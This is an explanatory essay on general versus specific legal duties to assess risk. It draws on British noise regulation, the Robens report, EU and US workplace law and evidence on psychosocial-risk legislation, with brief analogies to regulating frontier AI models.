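# General and specific duties to assess AI risk, and the measurements they require

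## What separates a general duty to assess risk from a specific one?

A duty to assess risk is a legal obligation to work out what harm an activity could cause and what to do about it. Employers have had such duties for decades, and legislators have begun to place them on the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An employer or developer with such a duty is called the duty holder.

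A general duty to assess risk leaves the method, the measure and the acceptable level of risk to the duty holder. A specific duty names the hazard and prescribes at least one of the method, the measure, the level that triggers action, and the safeguard. The two differ in degree. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats the closely related choice between broad principles and detailed rules as a spectrum, where the right point can vary between requirements and change over time.

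British workplace law, which grew out of an Act of 1974, contains both general and specific duties. Noise is a convenient case for comparing them because anyone with a sound meter can measure it and doctors know fairly well how it affects people.

### The five steps of an assessment

A duty holder assesses and responds to a risk in five steps. They identify a hazard (something with the potential to cause harm), estimate the risk, compare the estimate with a criterion for acceptable risk, control the risk if it is too high, and check that the control works. A legislator can specify any of these steps and leave the others open.

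Regulation 3 of the *Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* leaves nearly everything blank. Every employer must make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks to employees at work, and to other people whom the business affects, in order to identify the measures that safety law requires. The employer must review the assessment if there is reason to suspect that it is no longer valid, or if the work has changed significantly. Employers with five or more employees must also record the significant findings. For risks in general, the regulation contains no list of hazards, no method of estimation and no level that counts as too high. (It is more detailed about young workers: there the employer must take particular account of seven listed matters, among them inexperience and the way people handle equipment.)

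The general duty names no technology, so it also covers technologies its drafters did not have in mind. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, says on a September 2025 page about AI that it expects employers to carry out a risk assessment for uses of AI that affect health and safety, but it prescribes no method.

The *Control of Noise at Work Regulations 2005* specify all five steps for one hazard. The levels in the table are in dB(A), which are decibels (a logarithmic scale of sound level) adjusted for the ear's differing sensitivity to high and low pitches.

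| Step | General duty (1999, regulation 3) | Noise duty (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the hazard | Any risk to employees or others | Noise |
| Estimate the risk | Method left open | Observation, data on the equipment and, "if necessary", measurement; a formula defines exposure |
| Compare it with a criterion | No level given | Action values of 80 and 85 dB(A); limit value of 87 dB(A) |
| Control it | Whatever other safety law requires | Reduce noise as far as reasonably practicable; offer hearing protectors on request from 80, and supply them to everyone still at 85 or more; keep exposure at or below 87 |
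| Check the control | Review when the assessment may be out of date | Hearing tests for workers at risk; review of assessment and controls if noise has damaged someone's hearing |

Like the general duty, the noise duty calls for a "suitable and sufficient" assessment. It does not require every employer to buy a meter, and HSE's *How do I assess the risks?* says that measurements "may not even be necessary". The law fixes exposure as the quantity employers must estimate, but leaves them some freedom in how they do so. The estimate must be reliable, represent the work people actually do, and allow comparison with the action and limit values.

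### Four kinds of specificity

"Specific" can refer to quite different things, and the *Control of Noise at Work Regulations 2005* have examples of all of them.

Some provisions prescribe equipment or an action. For example, an employer who cannot bring noise exposure below 85 dB(A) by other means must provide hearing protectors and mark the area as a Hearing Protection Zone with a standard sign. An inspector can verify this by visiting the workplace.

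Others prescribe a process. The employer must consult the workforce, record the findings and, from 85 dB(A) upwards, set up "a programme of organisational and technical measures" to reduce exposure. A duty made up only of such steps is a management-based duty, which requires planning, documenting and reviewing risk control without prescribing a result. Its weakness is that an employer could complete every step and still have a workshop as loud as before.

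The limit value of 87 dB(A) prescribes a result. Nobody may work above it, and the employer chooses how to stay below.

Finally, a schedule of formulas sets out how to measure exposure, and the prescribed result depends on it. "87 decibels" means little until the law specifies the period, whose ear the noise is measured at, and whether hearing protectors count. Protectors count when exposure is compared with the limit value, but not when it is compared with the action values. An employer whose staff work all day at 95 dB(A) can therefore meet the limit with good earmuffs alone, but must keep looking for practicable ways to quieten the machines, because exposure without the earmuffs is still above the upper action value.

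### The exposure formula

*Schedule 1* of the noise regulations defines daily exposure as the steady level that would deliver the same sound energy over a standard eight-hour day. In the notation of the international standard to which it refers, with time in hours, the formula is:

L_EX,8h = L_Aeq,T + 10 log10(T/8)

Here L_Aeq,T is the average A-weighted level during the exposure, T is its length in hours, and L_EX,8h is the daily exposure. If a worker spends four hours at a machine that produces 88 dB(A) and the rest of the shift somewhere quiet, the correction is 10 log10(4/8) = −3.01. The daily exposure is therefore 84.99 dB(A), which rounds to 85 and reaches the upper action value. HSE's *Noise exposure ready-reckoner* (2020), a table that lets employers calculate exposure without logarithms, gives the same result, with 100 points for both four hours at 88 dB(A) and eight hours at 85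 dB(A).

For a day with several noisy jobs, the schedule adds up the noise energy from each. Suppose the same worker also spends one hour at 93 dB(A). The ready-reckoner gives 80 points for that hour, making 180 in total, which corresponds to about 87.5 dB(A). This is over the limit value, unless hearing protectors sufficiently reduce the level at the ear. A single meter reading would not have shown this, because the legal limit applies to level and time combined.

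### What an inspector can establish

Under regulation 3 alone, an inspector can quickly establish whether an assessment exists, whether the employer wrote down the findings, and whether anyone reviewed it after the work changed. Whether the assessment is "suitable and sufficient" is a matter of judgement, and the inspector has to look elsewhere for a standard to judge it by. In practice, much of the detail of the general duty comes from texts that are not themselves regulations. HSE's *Enforcement guidance framework* directs inspectors to codes of practice, European and domestic standards, and HSE's own guidance. Employers can use the same documents. According to HSE's *Management of health and safety at work*, the guidance on the 1999 regulations, employers who follow it will normally be doing enough to comply.

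A further difficulty is that HSE's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)*, which helps inspectors decide between advice, formal notices and prosecution, doesn't measure the size of a breach of the duty to assess risk. For other breaches, the inspector estimates the actual risk and the benchmark risk, which is what would remain if the duty holder met the relevant standards. The larger the difference, or "risk gap", the firmer the response should be. HSE puts the duty to assess risks outside this calculation, among the duties that "do not directly result in control of risk". Where an inspector finds both a poor assessment and poor controls, HSE wants the decision to be based mainly on the controls.

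Inspectors checking noise have numerical thresholds to start from. *Noise* (Steel and Smith, 2024), HSE's guidance for its inspectors, calls only for an estimate good enough to show whether exposure is likely to pass 80 or 85 dB(A). Sometimes the estimate needs no instrument. If people have to "really shout" to talk to someone two metres away for most of the working day, exposure is probably above 85 dB(A).

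The likely response then depends on the level. Steel and Smith grade exposure above 85 dB(A) as an extreme risk gap and exposure between 80 and 85 as a substantial one. At 85 or more, an employer who has neglected practicable ways of cutting the noise can expect an improvement notice, which is an order to put things right. At 87 or more, an employer who cannot supply hearing protectors immediately can expect a prohibition notice, which stops the work. The health-risk edition of HSE's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* applies the same reasoning to other hazards with numerical limits, treating a breach as more serious the further the employer exceeds the limit.

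A shared number also lets a regulator add up findings across sites. In one HSE campaign, according to the British Safety Council's *Noise induced hearing loss*, around 40 per cent of the fixed workplaces that inspectors visited had noise above the upper action value. (That is not in itself a breach, but it shows where protectors and hearing tests are compulsory.)

The noise duty still requires judgement. Its central obligation is to reduce exposure as far as is "reasonably practicable", and measuring the noise cannot establish what that means for a particular sawmill. Steel and Smith narrow the question by listing established controls for each industry. For instance, they consider it reasonably practicable to enclose a band resaw, a machine that produces 90 to 105 dB(A). HSE's *Construction Noise* distinguishes this kind of obligation from defined standards, which the regulations set without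 the qualification "reasonably practicable". Inspectors should consider prosecution when an employer misses a defined standard, for example by failing to supply hearing protectors above the upper action value.

A prescribed measure does not guarantee a good measurement either. The British Safety Council's *HSE inspections target hearing protection and noise control failures* describes how HSE is collecting noise reports, including those by outside consultants, to check against a quality checklist, and how it plans to act against "rogue" consultants. But an inspector can repeat a doubtful noise measurement more easily than a doubtful judgement that a risk is acceptable.

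The same contrast exists for AI. A developer may have a general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk, which is the EU AI Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The developer must then decide what to test and what result would be unacceptable, and a regulator who disagrees has to argue that the assessment was inadequate. A specific duty might instead require the developer to report the result of a named model evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do or tends to do under stated conditions. In that case the developer has either reported the figure or failed to, and a regulator with access to the model can run the test again.

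### Indicators, thresholds and intervention effects

An indicator, such as daily noise exposure, is a quantity that someone measures by a stated procedure and uses as evidence of a risk or of how well the risk is controlled. A threshold, such as 80, 85 or 87 dB(A), is the value of an indicator or risk estimate at which a stated action is required. An intervention effect is the measured difference in an indicator or in harm between a situation with a safety measure and the same situation without it.

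Some intervention effects on noise can be calculated. For example, halving the time on a noisy job lowers daily exposure by 3 dB. Others have to be measured in trials on real machines. Steel and Smith report reductions of 7 to 13 dB on one type of planing machine after operators slightly widened the gap between cutter and table. The effect of hearing protectors is harder to fix, because it depends on workplace habits as well as the protectors' rated reduction, especially on whether people keep them on. If a worker spends eight hours in 95 dB(A) and wears earmuffs rated at 25 dB throughout, the exposure at the ear is 70 dB(A). If the worker removes them for just half an hour, the energy formula gives a daily exposure of about 83 dB(A), a reduction of only 12 dB.

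Decibels at work are an indicator of the risk, which is hearing loss, and it takes separate research to connect the two. Steel and Smith draw on tables from 1988 for the link. They count a hearing loss as serious if it averages 25 dB or more over three frequencies, which is enough to interfere with social life. By the age of 60, 25 to 30 per cent of people have a loss this serious from ageing alone. After 40 years at a daily exposure of 85 dB(A), the share is about 35 to 40 per cent, and at 92 dB(A) it is 60 to 65 per cent. Two workers with identical exposure can therefore end up with very different hearing. A worker who stays just under 85 dB(A) for a whole career is still at some risk, since HSE's model puts the likelihood of serious loss between 80 and 84 dB(A) at "remote" rather than zero.

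A legislator can also set a threshold on an indicator before anyone knows how steeply harm rises with it. The noise regulations, for example, set separate thresholds for single loud peaks, at 135, 137 and 140 dB(C), which is a different weighting. Steel and Smith cannot grade the risk from such peaks in the same way, because there is too little data to predict which peak exposures make serious damage likely. Whether setting such a threshold is wise depends on the alternative, but no one should treat the number as a measured probability of harm.

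Lowering an indicator can create a different risk. Below about 70 dB(A) at the ear, a worker may no longer hear a warning signal or an approaching vehicle, so inspectors also treat over-protection as a fault. This is one reason the *Control of Noise at Work Regulations 2005* also require employers to consider factors that the exposure figure leaves out, such as warning sounds and chemicals that damage hearing in combination with noise.

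Hearing tests measure the harm more directly. Steel and Smith want employers to see anonymised results for groups of workers, because a cluster of new hearing loss can reveal a control that doesn't work in practice. But noise damage is permanent, and a test can detect it only after it has begun.

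## How did workplace law come to combine general duties with specific ones?

Before 1974, British workplace safety law consisted mostly of specific duties. Parliament had built it up over more than a century, usually by passing a statute about one danger after it had hurt people. Under section 14(1) of the Factories Act 1961, for example, employers had to fence the dangerous parts of machinery securely. An inspector who found an unfenced machine could cite the section without arguing about the size of the risk. But many workers were not covered by any safety statute.

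Britain added general duties to these rules in 1974. The United States had already put both general and specific duties into a single Act in 1970. The European Community adopted a general duty in 1989, with specific duties to follow under it.

### The Robens report

Reported accidents in British factories rose steadily in the early 1960s, and by the end of the decade about 1,000 people a year were dying at work. In 1967 the Labour government began to revise the existing Acts, but it gave up when it became clear that the new law would be the same kind as the old, with many of the same faults. In May 1970 the employment secretary, Barbara Castle, appointed a committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board. He was a contentious choice because the inquiry into the 1966 Aberfan disaster, in which a coal tip collapsed onto a Welsh village, had strongly criticised him and the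 Board.

The committee reported in July 1972. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) recounts that its members thought there was too much law and much of it was the wrong type. They counted nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of subordinate regulations. In England alone, five government departments and seven inspectorates administered them. A new regulation took five years on average to go from first draft to adoption, and one took fifteen, while industry kept introducing new materials and processes.

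The committee also thought the rules concentrated too much on physical conditions such as guards, ventilation and lighting, and neglected training, consultation with workers and how managers organised the work. In five out of six reported factory accidents, nobody had broken a specific regulation.

That last figure is weaker evidence against specific rules than it may seem. If a fencing rule works, the accidents it prevents never enter the statistics, and those that remain tend to be ones no rule addresses. A low share of accidents involving breaches could therefore mean that the rules were irrelevant, or that they were effective and there should have been more of them. The figure does suggest that perfect compliance with the regulations of the day would not have prevented most of the reported accidents.

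Finally, the committee believed that detailed rules led people to see safety as the inspectors' business, and it called the resulting apathy the most important single reason for accidents at work. It proposed "a more effectively self-regulating system", in which employers and workers would take more of the initiative. Its examples of good practice came mainly from large organisations with serious hazards, such as Esso's refinery at Fawley. One firm it visited had an accident rate about a fifth of its industry's. These examples show that a well-run company can do much more than the law requires, but they are poor evidence of how a careless company would behave under a looser law.

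By 1969, joint safety committees, in which managers and workers discuss hazards together, covered nearly 70 per cent of the workforce in factories with more than 50 employees. The Robens committee took this as a sign that voluntary arrangements were spreading. But the historian Christopher Sirrs, cited by Ashton, points out that the increase followed a minister's threat in 1966 to make such arrangements compulsory. The Robens committee recommended only a general duty to consult workers. Parliament later went further and gave recognised trade unions the right, from 1977, to appoint safety representatives.

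The Trades Union Congress (TUC) told the committee that it did not accept the case for replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care. It expected standards to suffer if inspectors could prosecute only for breaches of general duties. Neil Kinnock, then a Labour backbencher, joked that the committee's philosophy amounted to more safety through less law. But after the report came out, the TUC and the main employers' organisation wrote jointly to the government, asking it to legislate as soon as possible.

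The reform had other motives besides safety. *Risk, Responsibility and Robens* (Sirrs, 2016) connects the inquiry with wider concerns about the economy and industrial relations. These concerns turned officials' wish to tidy up the law into a re-examination of the state's role. The general duty was therefore partly a political settlement, and its adoption alone is not evidence that it prevents more accidents.

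The committee still wanted to keep specific duties. On the day of publication, the employment secretary told the House of Commons that the report recommended a single framework of legislation and a new national authority (Hansard, 1972). The framework would have a statement of general principles at the top, with regulations and voluntary codes of practice below it. The committee preferred codes wherever they were sufficient, because they were easier to understand and more flexible, and it wanted courts to accept them as evidence. It reserved strict regulation for serious problems. The noise regulations and their guidance still follow this pattern.

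### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 put most of this plan into law. Its general duties restate common law principles that judges had developed over many years in deciding claims. According to Ashton, the qualification "so far as is reasonably practicable" was the concession needed to get such broad duties enacted.

The courts had already interpreted "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A factory owner must therefore fit a cheap guard that would prevent amputations, but need not rebuild the production line to avoid a remote chance of a bruised finger. Because the disproportion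 must be gross, a precaution can be compulsory even when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the risk.

The test has no unit for measuring the risk and no set ratio at which disproportion becomes gross, so inspectors need industry guidance such as HSE's lists of noise controls.

Parliament did not attach the same qualification to regulations made under the Act. A regulation can therefore set a requirement that applies regardless of cost, such as the 87 dB(A) limit on noise exposure, or it can include the qualification, as the duty to reduce noise does. The 1974 Act thus allows a general duty covering every risk to work alongside firmer duties for hazards that regulators understand well enough to specify.

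The committee also proposed the improvement and prohibition notices that inspectors now use. An improvement notice sets out what one employer must change and by when, which in effect turns the general duty into a specific one for that workplace.

### The European Framework Directive

The explicit duty to assess risks in regulation 3 of the 1999 regulations comes from the European Community's 1989 Framework Directive (89/391/EEC), which requires employers to manage occupational risks preventively. The directive covers every type of risk and contains no exposure limits. According to OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), common rules were intended partly to let businesses in the single market compete on equal terms and partly to give workers a minimum of protection.

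Article 16(1) of the directive provides for "individual directives" on particular subjects. The first, also from 1989, concerns workplaces, and two from 1990 concern display screens and the manual handling of loads. Britain's 2005 noise regulations implement another. A member state that has implemented them all has a general duty for every risk and a growing set of specific duties under it.

This order has an advantage over the British one before 1974, since a hazard that no individual directive mentions still falls under the general duty. But it can be difficult to know what the general duty then requires. A 2017 evaluation of the EU's safety directives, described by OSHwiki, found that the Framework Directive had led more employers to manage safety systematically. But it also found that the role of some of the directive's provisions was not always clear where legislators had not developed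 more specific ones, especially as organisations and technology changed. *An Evaluation of the Policy Context on Psychosocial Risks and Mental Health* (Leka, Jain and colleagues, 2015) cites an earlier evaluation, which found that employers' assessments tended to focus on obvious risks and neglect long-term effects.

### The General Duty Clause in the United States

Section 5(a) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 places two obligations on American employers. They must comply with the standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issues, and they must provide a workplace free from recognised hazards that are causing, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm. The second obligation, known as the General Duty Clause, requires employers to remove hazards. Unlike the British and European general duties, it does not expressly require them to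 assess anything.

Congress wanted specific standards in place quickly, so it told the Labor Department to adopt existing federal standards and voluntary industry ones within two years, without the usual public consultation. This produced a large rulebook at once, but nothing in the Act requires OSHA to keep it current. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that hundreds of OSHA's requirements drew on about 200 voluntary standards, and that the vast majority had not changed since OSHA first adopted them.

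For hazards that no standard covers, OSHA has to rely on the General Duty Clause, and it carries the burden of proof. J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides, lists the four things that OSHA's own manual tells inspectors to establish:

- The employer failed to keep the workplace free of a hazard to which its employees were exposed.
- The hazard was recognised.
- It was causing, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.
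- There was a feasible and useful way to correct it.

An accident alone does not prove a violation. In one early case, the US Labor Department cited a construction company after a foreman died while riding on the running board of a front-end loader. A federal appeals court overturned the citation in 1973 because the department had not shown what feasible steps the company should have taken to prevent such rides. In Britain, the burden is on the accused employer to show that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

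The clause can still cover hazards that nobody would have thought to write a standard for. GAO describes how OSHA used it against Walmart after about 2,000 shoppers surged into a store for a holiday sale in 2008 and trampled a worker to death. The danger from large unmanaged crowds was known, and the company had not protected its staff from it.

OSHA officials told GAO that using the general duty clause takes significant resources and is not always an option, for instance when a hazard is just emerging or when OSHA cannot prove that the employer knows of it. This is a serious limitation, because one of the main attractions of a general duty is that it can cover a broad range of new risks. A general duty to assess risk is better in this respect, because an employer can breach it by failing to investigate, whereas under the American clause that failure may make the employer harder to prosecute.

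### The Benzene decision

OSHA could avoid these problems of proof in individual cases by setting a standard. In the late 1970s it tried to set one for benzene, an industrial chemical that can cause leukaemia, that would cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. For substances that cause cancer, OSHA's policy was to assume that no level of exposure was safe unless industry could prove otherwise.

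A federal appeals court rejected the new limit, holding that the Act did not give OSHA "unbridled discretion" to pursue risk-free workplaces regardless of cost. The Supreme Court agreed with the result on 2 July 1980. According to ELR's case summary, *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980), the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million was "sketchy at best".

The leading opinion placed the burden of proof on OSHA. According to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's judgment, the agency had to show that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million "at least more likely than not" presented a significant risk of material harm to health. This standard applies to whether a significant risk exists, not to an exposed worker's chance of falling ill. Under this rule, scientific uncertainty favours keeping the existing limit, whereas under OSHA's cancer policy it had favoured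 lowering it.

GAO reports that, because of the decision, OSHA now generally carries out a quantitative risk assessment for every health standard. The agency did not issue a permanent new standard for benzene until 1987. It also tried to save time by issuing a single rule that set or updated limits for more than 400 air contaminants. An appeals court struck that rule down in 1992 because OSHA had not adequately shown, for each substance, that existing exposure posed a significant risk and that the new limit reduced that risk as far as feasible.

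The emergency procedure has proved no easier to use. The Act lets OSHA issue a temporary standard immediately if workers face "grave danger" and the standard is necessary to protect them, but the agency must replace it with a permanent one within six months. In 1983 OSHA used this power to lower the limit for asbestos, estimating that six months of lower exposure would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths. A court found the estimate too uncertain to establish a grave danger over so short a period. OSHA had by then issued nine emergency standards, and courts suspended or overturned five of them at least in part. It issued no more before GAO's report.

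### How long a specific standard takes

GAO examined 58 significant standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010. On average, they took seven years and nine months from the first public announcement to the final rule. The slowest, on scaffolds in construction, took 19 years. The fastest, the rule on air contaminants that the court later threw out, took 15 months.

OSHA spends much of the time establishing that a standard is feasible. It has to show, industry by industry, that employers have the technology to comply and that the industry can stay profitable in the long run. Its staff visit workplaces to find out, but usually only where the employer agrees. If they need a survey of the whole industry, designing it and getting it approved takes at least a year. Consultation with small businesses can add about eight months. After OSHA publishes a proposal, it holds hearings where interested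 parties may cross-examine witnesses. Getting from a proposal to a final rule took more than three years on average. Congress can still overturn a finished standard, as it did with OSHA's ergonomics rule soon after the agency completed it.

The Benzene decision does not account for all of this delay. The experts and officials whom GAO interviewed put more weight on added procedures, changing political priorities and the strict standard that courts apply when they review OSHA's rules. They treated data problems and the agency's response to adverse rulings as secondary, though related, causes. Health standards, for which OSHA normally has to quantify the risk, also took less time on average than safety standards, which cover matters such as ladders and scaffolds. Health standards took six years and four months, and safety standards took eight and a half years. Part of the difference may be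 because Congress or the courts had set deadlines for a larger share of the health standards. In Britain, the Robens committee had complained of an average five-year wait long before the Benzene case, although it counted from the first draft.

Deadlines seem to speed up standard-setting. Nine of the 58 standards had timetables set by Congress or a court, and these took 55 months on average, about half as long as the others. Some of the nine were also exempt from normal procedures, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

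Congress took another approach to specific rules in section 112 of the Clean Air Act, where it listed the hazardous air pollutants itself. There were 187 at the time of GAO's report. The Environmental Protection Agency must set technology-based standards for their sources without first proving that each pollutant is dangerous, and must review the standards at least every eight years. The agency has still struggled with funding and court deadlines, but the comparison suggests that how quickly a regulator can set specific rules depends a good deal on what it must prove. A legislature that lets an AI regulator set thresholds will have to decide whether the regulator must first demonstrate a significant risk, or whether naming the hazard in the statute is enough.

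While a standard is pending, workers depend on general duties and on what employers choose to do. In 2006 OSHA received calls for an emergency standard on diacetyl, a butter flavouring that investigators had linked to severe lung disease in popcorn factories. OSHA did not issue one, partly because manufacturers were already improving ventilation and using less of the chemical. As of GAO's 2012 report, it had not proposed a permanent standard either.

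### Psychosocial risk, where there is no agreed limit

Psychosocial risk lacks the agreement on what to measure that existed for benzene, where the parties argued about the right number. *Mapping of national laws, collective agreements and jurisprudence concerning work-related psychosocial risks* (Cefaliello, Jain and Leka, 2026) defines psychosocial hazards as aspects of the organisation, design and management of work that can cause harm, such as excessive workloads, unclear roles, bullying and a lack of influence over how to do the job. It treats work-related stress as an outcome of these hazards, which should not be confused with the risk itself.

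Researchers can measure psychosocial risks by surveying workers. In a 2025 EU-OSHA survey reported by Cefaliello and colleagues, 44 per cent of workers said they faced severe time pressure or too much work, and 29 per cent reported stress, depression or anxiety linked to their job. These figures reflect workers' own judgements, and a workload that one person finds severe may suit another. According to OSHwiki, cause and effect are often unclear and the right solution is uncertain, so in many cases regulators cannot set a clear threshold for a healthy psychosocial environment. The law therefore tends to consist of general provisions on duties and processes, which companies find hard to apply and inspectors find hard to check.

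The Framework Directive covers psychosocial risk without using the term. It requires employers to adapt work to the individual, in particular to reduce monotonous work, and to have a prevention policy that includes the organisation of work and social relationships. The directive on display screens is slightly more explicit and mentions "problems of mental stress" among the things employers must assess.

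Most of the detail is in texts that are not legally binding. Leka and colleagues reviewed 94 European and international policies and scored each out of five on five criteria, such as its coverage of risk assessment and prevention. Most of the binding instruments scored 5 or less out of 25, while eleven voluntary ones scored 20 or more. The scores measure the texts' content, not their effects, but they show that an employer would have to look for instructions mainly in the voluntary texts.

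National laws vary more. OSHwiki sorts EU countries into those that add little to the Framework Directive, those that say employers must consider psychosocial risks or mental health, and those that expressly require a psychosocial risk assessment. *Psychosocial Risk Prevention in a Global Occupational Health Perspective* (Chirico, Heponiemi and colleagues, 2019) found no mandatory psychosocial assessment in 85 of 132 countries, but it treated missing data as an absence of regulation, so the true number may be lower. Such classifications are also not very reliable. OSHwiki lists Portugal as expressly requiring a psychosocial risk assessment, whereas Chirico and colleagues say Portugal covers psychosocial risk under employers' general duties.

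Belgium, Sweden, Britain and Japan illustrate how far a law can specify a duty without an exposure limit:

- **Belgium** expressly requires a psychosocial risk assessment, and OSHwiki names it as one of two countries that favour involving a specialist. Belgian law tells employers which aspects of work to examine, including its organisation, its content and relations between colleagues. It does not prescribe a score.
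- **Sweden** has binding provisions on workload, working hours and victimisation. An employer must match the resources available to the demands of the job, but there is no fixed index of workload to calculate.
- **Britain** has no specific rule and, as Chirico and colleagues note, relies on general duties. HSE's Management Standards describe good practice on demands, control, support, relationships, role and change. HSE offers a staff questionnaire to go with them, but employers are free to use another method.
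- **Japan** prescribes a measurement. Larger employers must regularly offer their workers a "stress check", a questionnaire about pressures at work, symptoms of stress and support from others. Workers with high scores can ask to see a doctor.

Japan's duty is the most specific of these about measurement, and it links an action to the result. However, the action concerns the individual worker, and an employer does not have to keep a department's average score below any limit. The questionnaire's section on symptoms resembles a hearing test more than a noise measurement, because it detects harm that has already begun. The duties in Belgium and Sweden focus on the causes of harm, but they give inspectors no figure to check.

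The European Parliament is now debating whether to make EU law more specific. In a draft report, Estelle Ceulemans, a member of the Parliament, argues that the Framework Directive lacks sufficiently specific and binding provisions on psychosocial risk, according to Agence Europe's *Estelle Ceulemans calls for mandatory assessment of psychosocial risks in workplace*. The European Commission's representative replied that the directive already "covers all occupational risks", according to Agence Europe's *Psychosocial risks at work MEPs agree with Estelle Ceulemans's findings*. But he added that the Commission was considering whether to take psychosocial risks into account in a revision of the directives on workplaces and display screens.

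## Do employers do more when the duty names the risk?

The Framework Directive places a general duty on every employer in the EU, but only some countries also name psychosocial risk or work-related stress in their own law. If naming the risk helps, employers in those countries should do more about stress than employers elsewhere in the EU.

"Doing more" can mean producing a document, such as a stress action plan. It can also mean changing working conditions, for example by adding staff to an overloaded team, or improving workers' health. One does not guarantee the next. A hospital can write an excellent stress plan and keep the same night rota, and a better rota may not help much if the main problem is a bullying manager. An AI developer could likewise publish a safety framework and go on testing and releasing models as before. Most of the European evidence concerns documents, because they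 are the easiest to ask about in a survey.

### A comparison of 35 countries

In *The impact of national legislation on psychosocial risks on organisational action plans*, Jain, Torres and colleagues (2022) reviewed the law of 35 European countries. They classed 19 as having specific legislation on psychosocial risks or work-related stress and 16 as having none, then combined this classification with two surveys.

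The first was a 2014 telephone survey of employers by EU-OSHA. Interviewers asked the person who knew most about health and safety at each establishment whether it had an action plan to prevent work-related stress. The study used answers from 35,765 establishments with at least ten employees. The second was a 2015 survey in which interviewers asked workers face to face about their jobs and how often they experienced stress. The study used answers from 24,702 employees in that survey.

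The two surveys did not sample the same workplaces, so the researchers could not match an employer's answer to those of its own staff. Instead, they calculated the share of establishments with a stress plan for each combination of country, industry and size, and assigned that share to every employee in the same combination. For example, an employee of a large Danish construction company received the share for large Danish construction companies, because the researchers did not know whether her own employer had a plan.

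The researchers sorted the questions about jobs into two groups. Job demands are pressures such as working at very high speed, handling angry customers or keeping up with a machine. Job resources are things that help people cope, such as control over the order of tasks, being consulted about objectives, and support from managers and colleagues.

The researchers analysed the data with a path model, a set of regressions estimated together. The model links law to stress plans, plans to demands and resources, and those to stress. Each link's standardised coefficient is the difference in the second quantity, in standard deviations, when the first is one standard deviation higher. A coefficient of 0 means no linear association. The researchers choose the direction of each link in advance, and the model cannot confirm it.

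| Link | 95% interval for the coefficient | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Specific law and stress plans | 0.19 to 0.21 | Documents |
| Stress plans and job resources | 0.09 to 0.12 | Working conditions |
| Stress plans and job demands | 0.02 to 0.05 | Working conditions |
| Stress plans and reported stress | 0.04 to 0.06 | Health |
| Job demands and reported stress | 0.41 to 0.43 | How conditions relate to health |
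| Job resources and reported stress | −0.03 to 0.00 (not significant) | How conditions relate to health |

Establishments more often report having a stress plan where the law names the risk. Given the averages and spreads in the study, a coefficient of 0.2 corresponds to a difference of about ten percentage points in the share with a plan. This is noticeable, but it concerns only whether an employer reports having a document.

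The association with working conditions is much weaker. Where the share of establishments with plans is ten percentage points higher, job resources score less than one point higher on a scale from 0 to 100. Job demands, which have by far the strongest link to stress, are very slightly higher where plans are common, and so is stress.

Jain and colleagues then looked separately at countries with and without specific law. Only the countries with such law showed a path from stress plans through greater job resources to less reported stress. Plans were also linked to a larger increase in resources in those countries. The two groups did not differ on job demands. The researchers concluded that the findings support more specific EU legislation, but they also questioned what employers put in their plans. They suspected that many employers offer training and counselling to individuals without changing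 how the work is organised.

The path to less stress is the study's only sign, and a weak one, that a specific duty might benefit workers' health. In both groups of countries, the direct link between plans and stress still pointed towards more stress. The simple correlation between having a specific law and reported stress was −0.01, so employees in countries with such laws reported almost the same level of stress as employees elsewhere.

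### Dates, coding and other explanations

Each survey covered a single point in time, so the study cannot establish cause and effect. Plans were linked to higher stress, probably because employers write them when staff are already struggling, or because a plan makes people readier to describe their work as stressful. Reverse causation could also explain some of the welcome results, since employers who already consult and support their staff may be more inclined to write plans.

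The two groups of countries also differ in ways unrelated to stress law. The countries with specific law include all four Nordic countries in the study and most of western Europe, while those without it are mostly in southern and eastern Europe. Wealth, the strength of trade unions and the quality of inspection could affect how employers treat stress, and the path model includes none of them. Job demands were somewhat lower in countries with specific law (a correlation of −0.09), but stress plans do not account for this. The laws may reduce demands in some way other than through stress plans, or richer countries may have both more stress laws and fewer jobs paced by machines.

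The interval of 0.19 to 0.21 also makes the main result look more certain than it is. The study has thousands of employees but only 35 national legal systems, and employees in the same country are not independent evidence about its law. Jain and colleagues ran a second analysis that allows for differences between countries. The association between law and plans was still significant, but at the 5 per cent level rather than the 0.1 per cent level found in the path model.

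A more basic problem is which countries count as having a specific law. The classification describes the law as of December 2021, but the surveys date from 2014 and 2015. The Swedish provisions the paper cites as an example took effect on 31 March 2016, after both surveys. The paper also places the United Kingdom and Ireland among the countries with specific law, though it acknowledges that their legal systems cover stress only indirectly. On stress, Britain has only its general duty and HSE's voluntary standards.

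Britain, which had a general duty backed by detailed guidance, had the highest share of workplaces with stress plans. According to the trade magazine ISHN, 57 per cent of British establishments with 20 or more workers reported one in the 2014 survey. Romania, Denmark, Sweden and Italy followed with around 50 per cent each, although Romania was classified as having no specific law. The Czech Republic and Estonia were classified as having specific law, but they were at the bottom, with less than 10 per cent each.

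Not all of these errors favour specific law. Estonia amended its safety Act in 2019, which local experts consider an important step on psychosocial risk, so its low figure in 2014 may reflect the older law. Counting it among the countries with specific law would then have made such laws look less effective than they were. ERR News' *Only 13.5% of organizations in Estonia have action plan* reported that Estonia's share in a later wave of the survey was 13.5 per cent, still among the lowest in Europe. Moving Britain to the other group would probably weaken the association. The net effect is hard to guess, and someone should repeat the analysis with the laws in force in 2014.

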